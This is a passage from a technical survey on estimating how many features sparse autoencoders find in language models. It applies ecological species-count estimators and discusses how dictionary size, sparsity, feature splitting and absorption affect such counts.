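where *K<sub>n,1</sub>* is the number of latents that fired in exactly one document, the same quantity as *Q*<sub>1</sub> in Chao2. The reasoning is that removing a document from the sample removes exactly the latents that fired nowhere else. Averaged over all the documents, the loss is *K<sub>n,1</sub>*/*n*, and each removed document stands in for the one nobody has read yet.

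Suppose 10,000 documents activate 12,000 of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary. Of those 12,000, 1,800 activate in only one document and 900 in exactly two. The next document should add 1,800/10,000 = 0.18 new latents on average, or about one for every five or six documents.

This number is an expected count, so it can exceed one, unlike the original Good–Turing estimate, which is a share. Ayed and colleagues applied it to genetic variants in people from four populations. From 20 Yoruba genomes, they estimated that the next one would contain about 88 new variants, and the estimate fell to 27 after 40 genomes.

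Dividing *K<sub>n,1</sub>* by the total number of presences turns it back into the estimated share of presences that belong to unseen latents. If the average document activates 2,000 different latents, the 10,000 documents contain 20 million presences, and the share is 1,800 in 20 million, or 0.009%. Coverage is then above 99.99%, even though 4,384 latents have not fired. Common latents supply nearly all the presences, so coverage can be very high by ecologists' standards while the tally of latents is still fairly incomplete. Two dictionaries can still be compared at equal coverage, but their coverage has to be matched to several decimal places.

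Ayed and colleagues also prove how accurate the estimator is. Let *W* be the average number of latents per observation, which is simply L0 when the observations are tokens. The mean squared error is at most

$$\frac{W^2}{n^2}+\frac{2n+1}{n(n+1)}W$$

or roughly 2*W*/*n* in a large sample. They show that no other estimator can make the worst-case error shrink faster than in proportion to *W*/*n*. For 10,000 documents with 2,000 latents each, the bound allows a typical error of 0.66, which is useless beside an estimate of 0.18. Their confidence interval is more helpful because it uses the observed counts. At the 95% level, it runs from about 0.15 to 0.25 new latents per document.

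That interval depends on the latents being independent of one another, and they aren't. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found latents in SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B that fire together in clusters, especially in small SAEs. TopK also makes latents dependent because it allows only *k* of them to fire per token, so one latent can fire only if another doesn't. This dependence invalidates the error bound and the interval. The estimate is still valid as long as the documents are independent, because an average of sums doesn't depend on how the terms are related. If a single odd document supplied 300 of the 1,800 latents that fired only once, the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives.

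### Four kinds of effort

Ecologists correct species counts for sampling effort, such as the number of traps or animals caught. A feature count depends on at least four quantities that could count as effort: the number of tokens used to evaluate the SAE, the number used to train it, the size of its dictionary, and the number of training runs. Only the evaluation tokens are sampling in the ecologist's sense. Running a fixed SAE on more of them reveals more of its fixed list of latents, and a researcher can undo the increase by discarding some of the text.

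Training on more tokens seems at first to be like setting more traps. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that an SAE has to encounter a feature during training to learn its direction. If the feature occurs with probability *p* and the training set holds *U* independent activations, the chance that it never appears is (1 − *p*)<sup>*U*</sup>. The same expression gives the chance that every trap misses a beetle species. Repeating the same activations doesn't help, because they still won't contain the missing feature.

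But more training data also changes the latents themselves. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs of about 16,000 latents on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, giving each one 128 million activations, counting repeats. The SAE explained 58% of the variance in new activations when only one million of its training activations were distinct, and 64% when all of them were. Both dictionaries were the same size, but their latents had different directions and thresholds. The better-trained dictionary isn't the other one with latents added, so rarefying it can't recover the dictionary that the smaller training set produced. Even with the same amount of data, a new run may produce many different latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable across runs when 64 were active per token, and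 almost none were when 256 were active.

Training dictionaries of different sizes on the same amount of data does not make them equally well trained. At the largest training budget in the study by Koriagin and colleagues, a dictionary of 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of its best explained variance with 20 million distinct activations, while one of 128,000 latents needed 160 million. Explained variance is also a poor test of whether a dictionary has learned rare features, because they barely affect it. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about an 82% chance of being absent from 20 million independent activations.

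Dictionary size limits how many features can be listed, no matter how much text is used. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating models, trained SAEs of different sizes on the same 50,000 inputs. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, 1,497 were active on at least one input, and in the one with 65,536 latents, 9,228 were. Because the inputs were the same, rarefying them should not be expected to remove the difference.

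Some methods let the data determine the dictionary's size. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the dictionary grows until new activations stop falling outside the regions already found. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, chat text produced 89 regions and computer code produced 42. These totals resemble a species count more than an SAE's dictionary size does, but they still depend on how coarse the researcher makes the regions.

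Each training run produces its own list of latents. Treating several runs as repeated surveys of one model therefore requires a way to match latents between runs, and the counts from a single dictionary don't provide one.

### Correcting for unequal amounts of text

The ecological correction applies directly to evaluation text. Suppose a latent fires independently on each token with probability one in a million. A sample of a million tokens misses it with probability (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 37%. A sample of ten million misses it with probability less than 1 in 20,000.

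Suppose two SAEs each have 10,000 common latents and 5,000 rare ones that each fire on about one token in a million. If a researcher runs the first SAE on ten million tokens and the second on one million, they will see practically all 15,000 latents fire in the first and about 13,160 in the second. The gap of about 1,840 comes entirely from the amount of text. Cutting the larger sample to one million tokens closes it, apart from chance variation.

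The hypergeometric formula for rarefying a catch of beetles also works when the sampling units are documents. The number of documents replaces the size of the catch, and the number of documents in which a latent fires replaces a species' abundance. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) already counts the protein sequences in which each of 16,384 latents fires and applies the same hypergeometric distribution. It does this to find which latents fire unusually often in one group of proteins, not how many latents a group activates.

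In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) plot something close to an accumulation curve, showing the share of latents that have fired at least once against the number of prompts for five SAE configurations. Several SAEs on a model's first layer reached more than 99% after thousands of prompts, while SAEs on deeper layers remained lower with similar amounts of text. The same amount of text can therefore give a nearly complete count for one layer while the count for another is still rising. In this situation, Chao and Jost prefer to compare samples at equal coverage rather than equal size.

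Counts of interpretable latents need even more text, because nobody can describe a latent from a single example. Joshi and colleagues exclude latents that fire on fewer than 20 prompts. A latent that fires on one token in a million is almost certain to fire at least once in ten million tokens, but it has only about a 0.3% chance of firing 20 times or more. Two studies that apply the same rule to different amounts of text will count such latents differently, even if their SAEs are identical.

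How much all this matters depends on how rare the latents are. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports 82,525 live latents across the 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. It classes a latent as dead if it never fires on 100,000 test positions, so a latent that fires on average once per 100,000 positions would have a 37% chance of being classed as dead. But the 18 dictionaries hold only 82,944 latents in total, so a longer test could add at most 419. In a dictionary with millions of latents, the same test would miss far more.

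Unequal sample sizes also distort comparisons of which latents fire. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) found that only 50 of 4,096 latents ever fired, and that the sets active in any two of its nine tasks overlapped by about 90%. The paper warns that this overlap may be inflated, because each set pools many messages and the tasks had different numbers of samples. It recommends comparing it with the overlap between random sets of the same size.

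### Documents as the sampling unit

Documents are a better unit than tokens for estimating how many latents a text sample has missed, although tokens are suitable for measuring how much text an SAE has processed. Neighbouring tokens share a subject, a language and often a sentence, so a latent for DNA sequences may fire on 300 tokens of one document and nowhere else. Counting tokens makes this latent look common, while counting documents records it as seen once, which better reflects how close the sample came to missing it.

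*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows how badly Good–Turing can fail on such sequences, using a process that either repeats its last item or draws a new one at random. Suppose it repeats 90% of the time and otherwise draws from a million equally likely items. After 10,000 steps it will have shown about 1,000 different items, leaving 99.9% of the million unseen. Only about 100 items will have appeared exactly once, so Good–Turing would estimate the unseen share at 100/10,000, or 1%. If the analyst counts each run of repeats as one observation, nearly every item appears only once and the estimate is close to the truth.

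Longer samples don't necessarily fix the problem. In the simulations in *Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026), the error of Good–Turing stayed about the same as the sequence grew. The paper's remedy is to leave out a window of neighbouring items when checking whether an item appears elsewhere in the sample. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of such sequences, no estimator's squared error can shrink faster than in proportion to the mixing time divided by the sequence length. The mixing time is roughly how many tokens it takes for the process to become nearly independent of its earlier state. If it is 500 tokens, a million tokens give about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

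Using documents as units is simpler when the text comes in many separate pieces. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) do this when they compare whole dictionaries in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* They assume that documents are independent draws and resample whole documents, rather than individual tokens, to see how much the result varies. Their intervals treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they cover variation from the choice of documents but not from retraining the SAEs.

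The usual bootstrap makes counts look too small. It draws as many documents as the original sample held, but with replacement, so each resample leaves out about 37% of them. In the example where 1,800 latents each appear in only one document, a resample would lose about 660 of those latents. Drawing smaller sets of documents without replacement avoids this bias. The documents should also be cut to the same length, since longer documents activate more latents, and near-copies of the same web page shouldn't count as separate documents.

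### Features that have no latent

For the dictionary with 16,384 latents, of which 12,000 have fired, 1,800 in one document and 900 in two, Chao2 gives

$$12{,}000 + \frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000}\cdot\frac{1{,}800^2}{2\times 900} \approx 13{,}800$$

This estimate is strictly a lower bound on how many latents in this dictionary can fire on text of this kind. It can help tell dead latents from rare ones. The dictionary has about 2,600 more latents than the estimate, and these may be dead or just too rare to have influenced it. A researcher can often check by running more text, which is far easier than doing another field survey.

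The dictionary size also provides a check that ecologists lack. If 14,000 latents had fired, 4,000 of them in one document and 1,500 in two, Chao2 would give about 19,300, more than the dictionary contains. Chao2 should give a lower bound on average, so an excess that large would suggest the documents were not independent draws.

But 13,800 is not an estimate of how many features the model has. An ecologist who traps a beetle of an unknown species can record it as something new, whereas an SAE must express every activation with its existing latents, and whatever they can't express remains as reconstruction error. A feature without a latent therefore never produces a singleton, a doubleton or any other entry in the table of counts.

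The formulas make the limit explicit. Under the Bernoulli product model, the expected number of latents seen in exactly one of *n* documents is

$$E[K_{n,1}] = \sum_{j=1}^{M} n\,p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

and the sum stops at *M*, the dictionary size. With unlimited text, the tally approaches the number of latents with *p<sub>j</sub>* above zero, which can't exceed *M*. If two models had 20,000 and 20 million features, their SAEs could still produce identical tables of counts, and every estimator based on those tables would give both models the same answer.

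This is a more serious limit than the one ecologists face with very rare species. A species that makes up one beetle in a billion will turn up if trapping goes on long enough, but a feature present in every tenth document will never appear in the counts if the SAE learned no latent for it. The missing feature may even make the survey look more complete, because if the SAE approximates it with other latents, those latents fire in more documents and fewer of them look rare.

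Reconstruction error is a more promising place to look for what the dictionary lacks. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the variance that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". But we can't tell from its size how many features are missing. Koriagin and colleagues found that an SAE with about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 32 explained 68% of the variance, while another design with the same number of latents and an L0 of about 100 explained 76%. At least part of the first SAE's error therefore probably came from the limit on how many latents could fire at once, rather than from missing features. The rest could come from a few strong features or many weak ones.

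## How does the count depend on dictionary size and sparsity?

The count includes only features that have a latent, so it depends on how many latents the researcher allows. A larger dictionary has room for more features, but its extra latents may represent features that a smaller one had already found, or they may stop firing. The count also depends on how many latents can fire on each token, because this affects whether a latent captures one feature or a mixture of several.

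### Larger dictionaries

In 2024 Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction improves as dictionaries grow. They trained TopK SAEs on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and fitted a formula of the form

$$L(N,k) = A(k)\,N^{-a(k)} + B(k)$$

Here *L* is the share of the variance left unexplained, *N* is the dictionary size (*M* in the SAE equation) and *k* is the number of latents active on each token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on dictionary size, so it sets a floor on *L*, which is about 0.20 in the fit at *k* = 32. A higher *k* lowers the floor and makes the first term fall faster as *N* grows.

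Lower error doesn't show that an SAE has found new features. Gao and colleagues point out that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is unfair, because a larger dictionary gives the SAE more latents to choose from when it picks the *k* that best fit an activation. The error would fall even if the extra latents only split up features that already had a latent.

The number of live latents is a more direct measure of growth, but it can lag far behind dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet:

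| Dictionary size | Share of latents dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. The much lower share of dead latents in the GPT-4 SAE suggests they were right.

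Some of the additional live latents covered new subjects. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents about earthquakes, and the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary. Other additional latents were narrower versions of ones the smaller dictionaries already had, which is called feature splitting.

### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

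Templeton and colleagues also checked which concepts had latents of their own. They gave Claude a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the phrase's last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list every borough.

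Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it appears in text. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and measured their frequency by searching for their names in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent were nearly the same for all three dictionaries. From this pattern, they expect that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

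Some of the 65% of latents classed as dead may be this rare, since a latent that fired on one token in 12 million would have about a 43% chance of not firing in the ten-million-token test.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the representation. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York state could together identify New York City. A rare concept could also lack a latent because it was rare in the SAE's training text or because it was rare in Claude's. The two texts were very similar, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

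### Dividing latents among features

Researchers could predict how the count should grow if each additional live latent captured one more feature. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when that condition fails. They treat SAE training as dividing *N* latents among features, adapting a model that Ari Brill developed for neural networks in general.

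Number the features from the most common to the rarest. Feature *i* is present in a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of activations and receives *n<sub>i</sub>* latents, and *L<sub>i</sub>*(*n<sub>i</sub>*) is the average loss when it is present, meaning the reconstruction error plus any penalty for active latents. If each latent serves only one feature and the features' directions are at right angles, the losses simply add up:

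$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The best SAE is the one whose allocation minimizes this sum. Neither assumption strictly holds in real models, because features in superposition overlap and feature absorption links one latent's activity to another's. Michaud and colleagues make both assumptions to keep the problem solvable.

When every feature is either on or off, one latent captures a feature completely and a second adds nothing, so the *N* latents capture the *N* most common features. This agrees with the link in Claude 3 Sonnet between how common a feature is and whether it has a latent.

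But some features take a range of values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop and colours on a curved surface. Researchers call these features feature manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that extra latents kept reducing the loss slightly, because each one could cover a shorter arc. The circle took up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off. Covering a curve with many narrow latents is called tiling.

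To see what tiling does to the count, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$$

A larger α means features become rare more quickly down the list. A larger β means the loss on a feature falls more quickly as the feature receives more latents.

One more latent for feature *i* reduces the expected loss by about β*p<sub>i</sub>n<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−(1+β)</sup>. In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would reduce the loss. Solving for *n<sub>i</sub>* gives

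$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

where κ depends on the size of the dictionary. The last feature to be found receives about one latent, and its position in the list is the number of features discovered, *D*(*N*). Setting *n<sub>i</sub>* = 1 at *i* = *D* gives κ = *D*<sup>γ</sup>, and adding up all the latents gives

$$N \approx D^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

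If α is smaller than β, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows roughly as *D*<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ). The two powers of *D* combine to give *N* ≈ *D*/(1 − γ), so the number of features found rises in proportion to dictionary size. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, γ is 0.75, and a large dictionary has about four latents for every feature found.

If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant, however many features are included. *N* is then proportional to *D*<sup>γ</sup>, which means that

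$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A dictionary eight times as large finds 8<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 4.8, times as many features. The gap widens with each further increase:

| Dictionary size, relative to the smallest | Features found when α < β | Features found when α = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.8 |
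| 64 | 64 | 23 |
| 512 | 512 | 108 |

In the last column, the number of features per latent falls to about a fifth of its starting value. The surplus latents may still be active and easy to describe. A latent for temperatures just below freezing could pass an interpretability test as easily as a latent for a separate feature. The count of interpretable latents could therefore rise eightfold while the number of features found rose only 4.8-fold.

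A single feature manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which the most common feature followed the power law for loss and all the others were on or off. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the most common one. A β of 0.05 would produce roughly this split, because an extra latent would then reduce the loss by about the same amount whether it went to the most common feature or to the three-millionth. In units of the most common feature's frequency, the reductions would be 0.05 × (97 million)<sup>−1.05</sup> and (3 million)<sup>−1.5</sup>, both about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

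### Do real SAEs lose latents to feature manifolds?

Michaud and colleagues "do not resolve" which regime real SAEs are in, because α and β are unknown for real models.

They tried to estimate α from two Gemma Scope SAEs by ranking the latents from most to least active. Firing rates fell as powers of rank with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. Under their own formula, however, the exponent should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative, outside the range the model covers. Tiling and feature absorption also distort firing rates, so these figures are weak evidence either way. A second, speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models themselves improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

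The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. For points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem even at an α of 0.07. For spheres in higher dimensions, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if the feature varied in strength, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, so training would not favour placing more latents there. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and call it probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime.

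Their check of real dictionaries also found little sign of heavy tiling, which should produce many latents with almost identical directions. They found no large group of such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose direction nearly matched another latent's, but in the one SAE they examined closely, the matching latents were dead.

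Bhalla and colleagues later found that some tiling does occur. Some latents for Llama 3.1 8B respond only to a narrow range of a concept's values, and groups of other latents redundantly cover the same part of the range, a mixture they call "dilution". One curved feature can therefore add several latents to a count, but the regime depends on how many more latents such features take up as the dictionary grows.

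### Tests with known features

The allocation model describes the best possible SAE, which training may not find. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data that let us check whether it does, because each SAE had one latent for each of the 3,200 known features.

In the simpler version of the test, every feature was equally common, appearing in one input out of 160. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch but lets the number vary from one input to the next, recovered three. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together, also recovered almost none. These last three designs still explained about 67%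 of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In the uneven version, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features in this version and the other designs recovered 7–9%, though the reconstructions were equally good.

These percentages change if features are weighted by how often they occur. Given the frequencies used in the test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that found exactly those 43% would have very high coverage in the ecologists' sense while missing more than half of the features.

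The artificial features occurred independently of one another, which real features don't. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the benchmark from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has correlated and hierarchical features. TopK again did best. With 20 latents active, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. With 100 active, it rose to 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others.

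*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes better recovery on the same benchmark, with its 4,096-latent SAEs learning roughly the first 4,096 of the 16,384 features. The paper's training settings differ from those of Korznikov and colleagues, so the two don't directly conflict, but the contrast suggests that recovery depends heavily on design and settings. TopK's success may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on real activations, SAEs with frozen random weights came close to fully trained ones for TopK as well as for the other designs.

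### The number of latents allowed to fire

Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between a simpler description, with fewer active latents, and a closer reconstruction, with more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 also has a right value, and that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong latents.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose features A and B have equal strength and directions at right angles. A appears alone in 10% of inputs and together with B in another 10%. The SAE has two latents, but only one can be active on any input. If the latents match A and B exactly, the SAE reconstructs each feature perfectly when it appears alone but loses one of them whenever both appear. If losing a feature adds a squared error of 1, the average squared error is 0.10.

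Replacing the latent for A with one that points halfway between A and B allows perfect reconstruction when the two appear together, and B still has its own latent for the inputs where it appears alone. When A appears alone, which happens on 10% of inputs, the mixed latent gives an error of 0.5, but the average error over all inputs is only 0.05. Training to minimize error would therefore favour the mixed latent over the correct one.

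The same thing happened in a larger artificial example with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, but the SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made from the true features at the same L0. A researcher choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct.

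Negatively correlated features also become mixed, with the latent for one including a negative amount of the other. A dictionary full of mixtures could have the right number of latents even if few of them represented a single feature.

The right L0 is harder to find in a language model, where nobody knows the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average similarity between latents' directions as a guide, since latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. For SAEs of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value also did best in tests of whether a few latents could predict a known property of the text. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Similarity sometimes stays nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at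 finding the best value. The same L0 can also be too high for some latents and too low for others.

Dictionary size also changes the best L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at that L0, the latents contained traces of features without their own latent. Varying dictionary size at a fixed L0 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size, because an L0 that suits one dictionary may be too low for a larger one.

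A lower L0 may raise the number of latents that pass an interpretability test. When Gao and colleagues explained the latents of GPT-2 small with short patterns of tokens, the explanations worked best for SAEs with many latents and few active at once. But when they tested SAEs for 61 known properties, such as sentiment or language, results improved as more latents could fire at once, then worsened. Choosing the L0 with the most explainable latents could therefore move an SAE away from the model's features.

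### What a count at one dictionary size can show

A count from one dictionary can show which common concepts an SAE has captured. In Claude 3 Sonnet, chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, so a missing latent for a frequently mentioned concept would be worth investigating. We could infer almost nothing from a missing latent for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens, because we wouldn't expect even the largest of the three dictionaries to have one.

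A count at one dictionary size doesn't give a model's total number of features, and it can't reliably rank two models either. Suppose that SAEs with 16,384 latents find 4,000 features in model A and 3,000 in model B. If the number found grows as *N*<sup>0.75</sup> for A and in proportion to *N* for B, where *N* is the number of latents, SAEs with 131,072 latents will find about 19,000 features in A and 24,000 in B. B overtakes A at about 52,000 latents. Ecologists have the same problem when two species accumulation curves cross, but they can remove individuals from the larger sample to find where the curves cross. This doesn't work for SAEs, because removing latents from a trained dictionary doesn't produce the dictionary that training at the smaller size would have found.

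Using the same dictionary size for both models doesn't ensure that their SAEs reconstruct activations equally well. Gao and colleagues found that, with *k* fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted scaling curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that the benefit of a larger dictionary also varied between layers of the same model.

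Zaher and colleagues could predict part of this variation from the shape of each layer's activations. In a separate experiment on 150 artificial manifolds, how fast error fell depended on the number of independent directions in which the data could vary locally. The error left at the largest dictionary size depended on how strongly the data curved. The estimates for most real layers rest on only two dictionary sizes, so they can't show how the curves bend at larger sizes. However, they suggest that 16,000 latents may describe one layer fairly well and another poorly.

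Matching SAEs on reconstruction error instead of dictionary size doesn't reliably make their counts comparable, since SAEs with the same error recovered anywhere from 7% to 43% of the features in the artificial data. Comparing models at several dictionary sizes, with L0 tuned separately at each, would at least show whether the same model has the higher count at every size tested. Researchers would still need a way to tell new features from narrower versions of old ones at each size.

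## When do several latents count as one feature?

Whether feature splitting should raise the feature count depends on the rule for deciding when latents represent the same feature. The best-known example comes from Bricken and colleagues. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a code that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One fired on digits within base64 strings and another on letters. The third was harder to explain until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found that every one turned into readable text, usually computer code.

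These latents could reasonably be counted as one feature or as three. All of them respond to base64, and the digit and letter latents have highly correlated effects on the model's predictions, except that the digit latent makes the ten digits less likely to come next. This makes sense because the model reads "78" as a single token, so a token "7" is never followed by a token "8". Merging the two latents would hide this difference, while keeping them apart counts base64 more than once. Splitting can also go much further, as in another dictionary from the same study that had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts.

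### Absorption

When a feature splits cleanly, the narrower latents together cover everything the broad one did. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) studied this using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B short lists of words with their first letters, ending in a word whose letter the model had to supply, and recorded the activations on that last word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space best separating words that start with that letter from other words. They then looked for the latent that best matched each probe.

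No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer words but fired on more words that start with other letters.

One SAE with about 16,000 latents had a latent that fired on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent's contribution reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than removing any other latent's. This effect was no longer significant when the "starts with S" component was first taken out of the latent's direction. The "short" latent was therefore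 supplying the information about the first letter.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues start with the words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and another latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the share of words that meet this test. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. A later paper, *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of measure and found an average rate of 19% for BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with an average of 100 latents active.

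These rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where several latents together represent the first letter or the main latent fires weakly. The test also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the information about the first letter to a later token, so removing a latent on the original word has little effect.

Chanin and colleagues measured splitting separately by adding latents one at a time to a classifier for each letter. They counted a latent as part of a split if adding it raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both misses and false alarms. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Splitting was more common at lower L0. The F1 threshold is a fairly clear rule for grouping latents, but it requires examples labelled with the property in question,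 and nobody has such labels for most latents in a large dictionary.

### Why sparsity training rewards absorption

Suppose the features "starts with S" and "the word *short*" have directions at right angles, and both have strength 1 whenever the word "short" appears. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature needs two active latents on that word, with activations totaling 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent can then be inactive on "short" and still activate on other words that start with S.

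Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second is sparser. A penalty on the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1.41. Under TopK, the SAE needs one active latent instead of two, which frees a place for another latent that could reduce the error elsewhere. As Jin and colleagues show, this advantage doesn't depend on the two features having equal strength. If their strengths are *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, separate latents have a total activation of *z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>, while a combined latent needs only

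$$\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2} < z_1+z_2$$

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in artificial data with four features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one was present. The SAE learned a combined latent for the two, and the latent for the common feature fired only when the rarer one was absent. This lowered the average number of active latents from 0.40 to 0.35 per input without losing accuracy.

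The count was still four, so absorption doesn't necessarily change the number of latents, but it makes related latents harder to recognize. The "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent never fire on the same token, so a search for latents that fire together would not connect them. As more words get their own latents in larger dictionaries, the general latent may cover fewer cases and could eventually stop firing. The count would then include latents for many words starting with S but none for the property they share.

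### Four ways to match latents

Researchers can compare two latents by their directions, by when they fire, by their effects on the model's output, or by their written explanations. Suvorikova and colleagues give exact definitions of the first three. Direction similarity is the cosine similarity between the latents' directions. Activation similarity is

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

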